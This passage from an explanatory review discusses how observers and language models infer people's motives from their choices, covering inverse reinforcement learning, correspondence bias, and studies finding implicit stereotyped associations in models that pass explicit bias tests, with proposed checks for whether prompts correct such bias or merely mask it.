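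They then tested the relationship on simulated agents that overestimated their control or undervalued the future, and on ten people playing a game about landing a spacecraft. The players tended to misjudge gravity and crash before they had moved far enough sideways. As the assumed choice model moved closer to the players' real behaviour, the inferred location of the landing pad became more accurate. But the researchers improved the model by mixing in a growing share of behaviour copied from the players, so each change moved it directly towards the truth. Someone revising a choice model of commuters might instead correct one error and introduce another.

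Skalse and Abate object that Hong and colleagues assume a single reward function fits the data best, which is rarely true of real data. They also object to the measure of error. Doubling a reward function changes its numbers without changing any preference, and two small reward functions with nearly the same numbers can express opposite preferences. Hong and colleagues acknowledge both limitations. Their result gives some reason to expect that better choice models will usually produce better inferences, but Skalse and Abate show that an observer can't rely on this without restricting the possible motives. Neither result implies that more data would correct the inference. In the ticket example, more trips of the same kind made the observer nearly certain of the wrong motive.

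### Varied situations and modest assumptions

An observer can do better by choosing what to watch and by learning the constraints, such as when payday falls. If the observer knows only that half of the woman's trips come after payday, someone short of money would take the more expensive bus on a random day with probability 0.45. Seeing her take it once then lowers the probability that she is stingy from 0.8 to 0.47. If the observer knows that the trip came after payday, the probability falls to 0.33.

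The observer can also use some occasions to test the choice model. Suppose her employer refunds all fares for a week. Stinginess and a shortage of money then give her little reason to take the cheap bus, so if she keeps taking it, something else explains the choice, such as habit or the leftover tickets. The observer can then correct the 80% before using it to judge her motive.

Shah and colleagues tested a general version of this idea. Their program tried to learn the planner, the process that turns what a person wants into behaviour, instead of assuming one. They started from the assumption that a person plans in the same way in similar situations. This still leaves a person who pursues a goal indistinguishable from one who pursues its opposite and always fails, so they added one of two further assumptions:

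- The person is close to optimal. The program first trains its planner to imitate an ideal agent and then adjusts it to fit the person's behaviour.
- The observer knows what the person wants in some tasks. The program learns the planner from those tasks and uses it to infer the rewards in the others, much as the week of refunded fares would allow.

Both methods were tested on 12 kinds of simulated agent moving around a grid. Some were shortsighted, overconfident or too cautious, and half also made random errors. The score is the reward that an ideal planner would earn by acting on the inferred reward function, as a percentage of the most it could have earned.

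| How the program treated the agent's planning | Average score |
|---|---|
| Assumed perfect planning | 67.0% |
| Assumed the Boltzmann rule | 79.7% |
| Learned the planner, starting from a near-optimal one | 85.0% to 86.4% |
| Learned the planner from tasks with known rewards | 89.5% |
| Learned the planner without either assumption | −3.9% to 2.6% |

The ranges cover two training procedures. Without either assumption, the program learned almost nothing useful about what the agents wanted from thousands of examples of their behaviour. A rough assumption that people are fairly good at getting what they want added more than 80 points.

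The gains from learning the planner were smaller than they might seem, because the program's neural network could only plan approximately. For an agent without any bias, inference with an exact planning method scored 98.1%, compared with about 87% for each learning method. Shah and colleagues conclude that flexible learning has to be combined with knowledge of particular human biases. The tests also involved no real people. The researchers call it a strong assumption that a person plans the same way in every task, since people may have different biases in different tasks.

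### Keeping every reward function that fits

When choices leave several explanations open, an observer can report all of them. In inverse reinforcement learning, the feasible reward set contains every reward function consistent with the observed behaviour. The observer removes the reward functions that the behaviour rules out, without assigning probabilities to the rest.

Let v be what the faster bus is worth to the commuter in pounds, between 0 and 10. The observer assumes that no choice leaves her more than 50p worse off than her best option. If she takes the cheap bus when it saves her £2, v is at most 2.50. If she takes the faster bus when it costs £1 more, v is at least 0.50. If she also takes the cheap bus when it saves her £1.50, the upper limit falls to 2.00. Repeating any of these trips at the same prices, however often, does not change these limits.

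Suppose she takes the faster bus when it costs £3 more, which requires v to be at least 2.50. No value fits all her choices, so the observer knows that something is wrong. The 50p allowance may be too small, or her circumstances may have changed because she has been paid. Bayes' rule would still have returned a posterior. But a wrong assumption does not always make the set empty, and an allowance that is slightly too small may exclude the true value without the observer noticing.

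Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, developed this approach for several imperfect people who share the same reward function. Each person k has a declared limit εₖ on how far their behaviour falls short of the best possible. The program keeps a reward function r only if, for every person,

(best total reward possible under r) − (total reward of person k's behaviour under r) ≤ εₖ

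Each new person adds a condition, so the set of possible reward functions can shrink but never grow. Kim and colleagues proved that it must shrink if the new person does things that nobody did before and their declared limit is small enough. They also gave conditions under which the set converges to the right reward functions even if nobody behaves nearly optimally, as long as the group covers enough different situations.

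They tested this on simulated travellers crossing a grid with 20 shortcuts, where each traveller knew only one. The error was how far the truly best route fell short of the best route when both were scored by the inferred reward function, so 0 is ideal. With one traveller, the error was 0.389 for the new method and 0.564 for a standard method that assumes noisy rationality. With 20 travellers, the errors were 0.043 and 0.550. The standard method barely improved because it gives high rewards to whatever people do often, and most of the travellers missed most of the shortcuts. An observer makes a similar mistake by concluding that a commuter likes the cheap bus because she takes it often.

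The method depends on the declared limits, which Kim and colleagues acknowledge may be unknown in practice. A limit that is too strict can rule out the true reward function, while a loose one rules out very little. Treating different people as having the same reward function is also a strong assumption when the question is about one person's motives. An observer could instead use that person's choices in different weeks, if her tastes have stayed the same.

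Even with correct limits, the set always includes a reward function that values everything equally, because every choice is equally good under that function. To select one reward function from the set, Kim and colleagues assume that some other behaviour, such as acting at random, is much worse than the observed behaviour. They then look for the function that most clearly favours the observed behaviour over the other. For the commuter, the observer would have to assume that her choices serve her own goals better than tossing a coin to pick a bus would.

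## Testing whether a bias is corrected or only hidden

Masking means changing the explanations a language model states without making its inferences about motives more accurate. In the bus example, a prompt that lowered the probability of stinginess from 0.8 to 0.5 could correct the bias or mask it, depending on how many such commuters are stingy. To tell which, researchers need to know the right answer and to test the model on questions beyond the one the prompt targets.

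### When a dispositional explanation is an error

Correspondence bias, also called the fundamental attribution error, is the tendency to explain an act by the person's character even when the situation constrained it. In a classic 1967 experiment by Edward Jones and Victor Harris, students read an essay for or against Fidel Castro. Some learned that the author had chosen the position, and others that an instructor had assigned it. Both groups inferred that the author agreed with the essay, though the second group did so less strongly. Jones and Harris considered the second group's inference illogical, because the assignment already explained the essay.

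Walker, Smith and Vul (2015), in *The "Fundamental Attribution Error" is rational in an uncertain world*, argue that the readers' inference was reasonable. An assignment rarely makes everyone do the same thing. When Steven Sherman asked students in a 1980 study to write in favour of a controversial school policy, fewer than 70% complied. If half of all students support Castro, and all supporters but only 70% of opponents write a pro-Castro essay when assigned one, then such an essay raises the probability that its author supports him from 50% to 59%. The probability should stay at 50% only if every opponent complies.

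Their general model concerns a museum visitor who may or may not leave a donation:

P(donates) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(s + d)))

Here d is the visitor's generosity and s is how strongly the situation encourages giving. A visitor with d = 1 donates 73% of the time when nobody is watching (s = 0) and 92% of the time when an attendant is watching (s = 1.5). Walker and colleagues then infer the visitor's generosity from a donation, starting from an average of 0. In a neutral situation, the estimate rises to 0.39. If the attendant has pleaded that the museum is about to go bankrupt (s = 3), it rises only to 0.08. If the visitor has to skip lunch to donate (s = −3), it rises to 0.75.

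The model also explains a result that is hard to reconcile with the idea that people always overestimate the role of character. In a 1982 study by George Quattrone, participants read an essay about legalising marijuana and learned that its author already held the view it expressed. They still inferred that the experimenters had put pressure on the author to write it. If neither attitudes nor situations fully determine behaviour, a person's act gives some evidence about both.

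This defence has limits, several of which Walker and colleagues acknowledge in *Reconsidering the “Bias” in “The Correspondence Bias”* (2022). The original studies did not record how strong participants thought the pressure was, so the researchers had to assume a value. They reproduce the pattern of the judgements but do not establish that the size of the judgements was right. The classic data also fit another account, in which readers first wrongly believed that the assignment compelled everyone and then failed to allow for it. Walker and colleagues reject this account as less simple. They also leave out the quiz experiments by Lee Ross and colleagues, another standard demonstration of the bias.

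Even an observer who reasons correctly can start from wrong beliefs about the situation. Walker and colleagues accept that a model which assumed people underestimate situations would only restate the bias as probabilities. In a 1995 study by Michael Morris and Richard Larrick, participants' judgements were consistent with their own stated beliefs, which included that 85% of people would write the assigned essay. Whether those judgements were also accurate depends on how many people really would write it.

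The same standard applies to a language model. With the invented figures above, an answer of 59% is correct even though it leans towards attitude as the explanation. An answer of 85% would be correct only if about 18% of opponents complied, so here it shows attribution bias. One wrong answer proves little, because about 41 of every 100 authors correctly given a 59% probability of supporting Castro will oppose him. Researchers therefore need either a sound base rate or many cases in which they know the motive.

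### Finding cases with a known motive

The easiest way to know an agent's motive is to simulate the agent and set its reward function. Researchers can then check whether a method recovers that function. But they also write the agent's planner, and a method that assumes the same planner has an unfair advantage. The planning model of Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, for example, became much less accurate when agents planned more crudely than it assumed. If a language model plays the agent, as Gemma 2 played Alice, the character may also act out stereotypes that the model under test has learned from similar text, and the two models would then agree because they share those stereotypes.

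Experiments can give real people incentives, such as a bonus for finishing a task quickly. Their behavior then reflects human planning, but they may also want to please the researcher or enjoy themselves. The bonus is also part of their circumstances, so correctly naming it as the goal does not show that a model can tell character from circumstances. To test that, researchers would have to measure people's tastes beforehand and then vary the pressures on them.

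Researchers can test a model on held-out choices, which they hide from the model and ask it to predict. This test works for real people whose motives nobody knows. But different motives can lead to the same choices, as with the two women who had opposite tastes and opposite skill. A model can also predict a habit correctly while being wrong about the reason for it. The test is most useful when the held-out choices come from a new situation in which the rival motives would lead to different choices.

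For most everyday acts, the most direct evidence of motive is what people say about their reasons. But they may not know their reasons, or may prefer a flattering version. Allen Edwards found in the 1950s that people tend to claim desirable traits and deny undesirable ones. People also tend to blame circumstances for their own failures, so a model could score well against self-reports by making excuses for everyone. Labels from outside annotators, which Salemi and colleagues used for the disaster tweets, avoid this problem but only show agreement between observers.

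### Four checks

One check is to run the same update on the same choices with two opposite priors, such as 80% and 20% for thrift. If the choices favour another explanation by 2 to 1, the posteriors for thrift are 67% and 11%, so the answer still depends mostly on the prior. If they favour it by 100 to 1, both posteriors fall below 4%. Convergence means that the choices have outweighed the prior, but a wrong choice model can still lead both updates to the same wrong motive. The main restaurant test used equal priors, so it did not include this check.

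Researchers can also swap the prior when a language model does the updating itself, by changing the base rate in the prompt. With two possible motives, Bayes' rule multiplies the odds under either prior by the same factor. If the prior odds of thrift are 4 in one prompt and 0.25 in the other, 2-to-1 evidence against thrift should halve them to 2 and 0.125, which are probabilities of about 67% and 11%. A model that answers 67% and 50% has not used the base rate and the choices consistently.

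Another check is to change only the situation. In the lunch example, the correct probability of thrift is 80% when the man can choose from five dishes and 50% when the kitchen has only one left. Suppose a model answers 85% and 80%, and a prompt to consider his circumstances changes these answers to 60% and 55%. The one-dish answer is now more accurate, but the five-dish answer is 20 points too low, and the gap between them is still 5 points instead of 30. The prompt has made the model more lenient but no more sensitive to the facts.

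It helps to include a circumstance that discourages the act. If the host urged everyone to order the steak and the man still chose the cheapest dish, thrift becomes more likely, just as a donation by someone short of lunch money suggests more generosity. A model that only mentions pressures more often may wrongly lower the probability of thrift here too. Adding an irrelevant sentence, like the one about the armchair in Wu and Shi's study, shows how much the answer changes just because the prompt is longer.

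Asking for a prediction can reveal a judgement that the stated explanation hides. Suppose that, after a prompt about circumstances, the model puts the probability of thrift at 52%. It also estimates that thrifty diners order the cheapest dish 80% of the time and others 20% of the time. It should then give a 51% chance that the man will order the cheapest dish next week from a full menu. If it says 75%, its prediction implies a 92% probability of thrift:

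(0.75 − 0.20) / (0.80 − 0.20) = 0.92

The mismatch shows that the model's explanation and prediction come from different judgements, and the man's later orders are evidence of which is closer to the truth. In a similar comparison in medicine, Capstick and colleagues found that GPT-3.5 Turbo's predictions did not match its stated prior.

The remaining check looks for the old bias in a task that the prompt does not mention. After asking the model to consider the man's circumstances, researchers could ask whether he or a colleague should plan a generous farewell dinner. If the model passes him over as often as it did without the prompt, the earlier judgement may still be affecting its decisions. This check is informative only if the task showed the bias without the prompt. Otherwise, a fair result could mean that the bias never affected the task.

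### One experiment that combines the checks

A single experiment with real people could run all four checks:

1. Six hundred people make many choices between meals at different prices, paying with real money. Their choices show how much each of them cares about price, and the researchers call the top half price-conscious.
2. Each person later orders one lunch. A computer randomly assigns them a free choice, a low spending limit, or a host who recommends the most expensive dish.
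3. A language model reads a short description of the person, the situation and the order, and gives the probability that the person is price-conscious.
4. The model predicts what the person will order a week later, with no limit and no host.
5. The model chooses which of two participants should plan the farewell dinner, without any question about motives.

Because the computer assigns situations at random, the three groups should care about price equally on average. For each situation, the model's probability that someone who ordered the cheapest dish is price-conscious should match the share of price-conscious people among those who ordered it. If that share is 80% for people with a free choice but 55% for people with a spending limit, the model's answers for the two situations should differ by about 25 percentage points.

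The researchers would compare four ways of getting the answer, running each one with two opposite priors.

| Condition | How it works |
|---|---|
| Plain question | The model explains the order without further instructions |
| Situational prompt | The model first has to weigh the person's circumstances |
| Update with the model's own figures | A program combines a prior with the model's estimates of how each kind of person would order |
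| Update with fitted figures | The same program estimates these probabilities from other participants' orders |

The main measure would be the average squared difference between the model's probability that a person is price-conscious and the truth, coded as 1 if they are and 0 if not. The researchers would also record how much the answers differed between the two priors, how much they changed between situations, the accuracy of the predictions for the following week, and how often price-conscious people lost out in the dinner task.

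If the bias were only hidden, the probabilities of price-consciousness would fall in all three situations, but accuracy and prediction would not improve and the dinner task results would not change. If it were corrected, accuracy and prediction would improve, and the differences between situations would move closer to the correct ones. If the update worked well with the fitted figures but badly with the model's own, the problem would be the model's assumptions about how people choose.

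The experiment would test only one motive, with small sums of money. It would also rely on the normative assumption that people mostly choose what they want, since the researchers would use choices to decide who is price-conscious.

### Biased associations in models that pass bias tests

The strongest existing evidence of hidden bias concerns stereotypes. In *Explicitly unbiased large language models still form biased associations*, Bai, Wang and colleagues (2025) began with GPT-4, which did well on standard tests. When a question's text did not contain the answer, GPT-4 correctly replied that there was not enough information 98% of the time. One such question describes an unemployed Black person and an unemployed White person and asks who didn't work hard enough to keep their job. A model that names either person makes a dispositional attribution without evidence.

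They then gave eight models, including GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, a test based on psychologists' work on human associations. The prompt lists words in random order and asks the model to write one of two names or group labels after each. The score is

share of the first group's words that fit its stereotype + share of the second group's words that fit its stereotype − 1

If a model assigns Julia seven words, six of them about weddings and homes, and assigns Ben seven words, six of them about offices, its bias score is 0.71. Complete stereotyping scores 1, and an even split scores 0. In one answer, GPT-4 assigned all eight pleasant words to "white" and all eight unpleasant ones to "black". Across more than 33,000 prompts, the models showed bias on 19 of 21 stereotypes about race, gender, religion and health.

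In a second test, the models made decisions without being asked about stereotypes. For example, a model wrote short profiles of Julia and Ben, a married couple, and then suggested who should lead a workshop on weddings and who should lead one on management. The models' decisions were also biased for 19 of the 21 stereotypes, although less strongly. GPT-4 was more likely to recommend White candidates for executive jobs and Black candidates for secretarial ones.

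An earlier version of the paper, *Measuring Implicit Bias in Explicitly Unbiased Large Language Models* (2024), reports that the odds of a discriminatory decision were about 2.7 times as high for each one-point rise in GPT-4's association score. It also reports that GPT-4 was less biased when it judged one person with a yes or no than when it compared two people. A test of motive attribution that asks about one person at a time could therefore miss a bias that affects comparisons.

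The first result is weaker than it looks because GPT-4 did both tasks in the same prompt, so it may have made a decision that matched the stereotyped associations it had just written down. The word test also forces the model to choose one label for every word, and some associations may reflect knowledge that a stereotype exists. Bai and colleagues do not necessarily want a model with no such associations, since it might be unable to recognise stereotypes. They tested models from 2023 and early 2024, and did not ask them in either test why someone had acted.

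Later studies have found the same gap between what models say about groups and what they associate with them. *Explicit vs. Implicit* (2025) found little explicit stereotyping but significant stereotyped associations in every model it tested, including Claude 3.5 Sonnet and the largest Llama 3.1 model. *Implicit bias in safety-aligned large language models* used the word test in medical settings and found an average bias score of 0.38 over 12,000 tests. Larger models showed more bias, with scores of 0.47 for a DeepSeek model and 0.45 for GPT-4o, compared with 0.22 for a very small Qwen model.

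Training intended to make models fairer may even widen the split. In *Aligned but Blind*, Sun, Mao and colleagues (2025) found that alignment, which trains models to follow human values, increased implicit bias in their outputs. They attribute this to reduced awareness of race. A prompt that discourages explaining behavior by character might have a similar side effect when models guess people's motives, but their experiments do not test this.

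Reasoning and follow-up questions help to some extent. *Inference-Time Reasoning Selectively Reduces Implicit Social Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that reasoning before answering can reduce implicit bias in some cases. In *Could you be wrong* (2025), a follow-up prompt led ChatGPT to point out the bias in its own word associations, which GPT-4 had mostly failed to do when Bai and colleagues asked it to moderate its answers. But a model that can describe a bias when prompted may still act on it in the next task, so the follow-up has to ask the model to make a decision as well as comment on its bias.

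### Explanations as actor and as observer

Malberg, Poletukhin and colleagues (2024) test the fundamental attribution error directly in *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs*, a benchmark covering 30 biases. They gave 20 models 30,000 tests set in 200 business scenarios, such as a manager deciding whether to continue a drug trial. Each test has two nearly identical versions, and the score depends on how much the model's answer changes between them. For the fundamental attribution error, the model explains an act once as the person who did it and once as an observer.

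In most of the benchmark, the score is

k · (a₁ − a₂) / max(a₁, a₂)

where a₁ and a₂ are the two answers, and k is 1 or −1 depending on the order of the options. GPT-4o scored 0.18 for the fundamental attribution error, compared with 0.60 for anchoring. A model that answers at random scores about 0 on average. The size of a score is hard to interpret because it depends on where the answers fall on the scale. On a seven-point scale, a change from 1 to 2 scores 0.50, but a change from 6 to 7 scores only 0.14.

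A difference between the two roles shows that the model's explanation depends on which role it takes. If the facts are the same in both versions, at least one answer must be wrong, but the score can't show which, since the model may be too lenient as the actor, too harsh as the observer, or both. A score of zero doesn't show that the explanations are right, since a model that blames character equally in both roles would score zero, and so would a model that blames circumstances for everything.

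A prompt that made the two answers match would therefore improve the score without necessarily improving the explanations. Li and colleagues avoided this problem in their tests of AI agents by including failures whose causes they knew. A test about motives could similarly include acts by people whose preferences the researchers had measured.

None of these studies ran all four checks on judgements about people's motives, though some earlier experiments come close to one of them. Gelpí and colleagues changed only whether the Japanese restaurant was open, and LAIP's answer moved in the right direction. But Bob was fictional, so there was no measured preference to show how large the change should have been. Qiu and colleagues gave their Bayesian program opposite priors but did not report whether its own conclusions converged.
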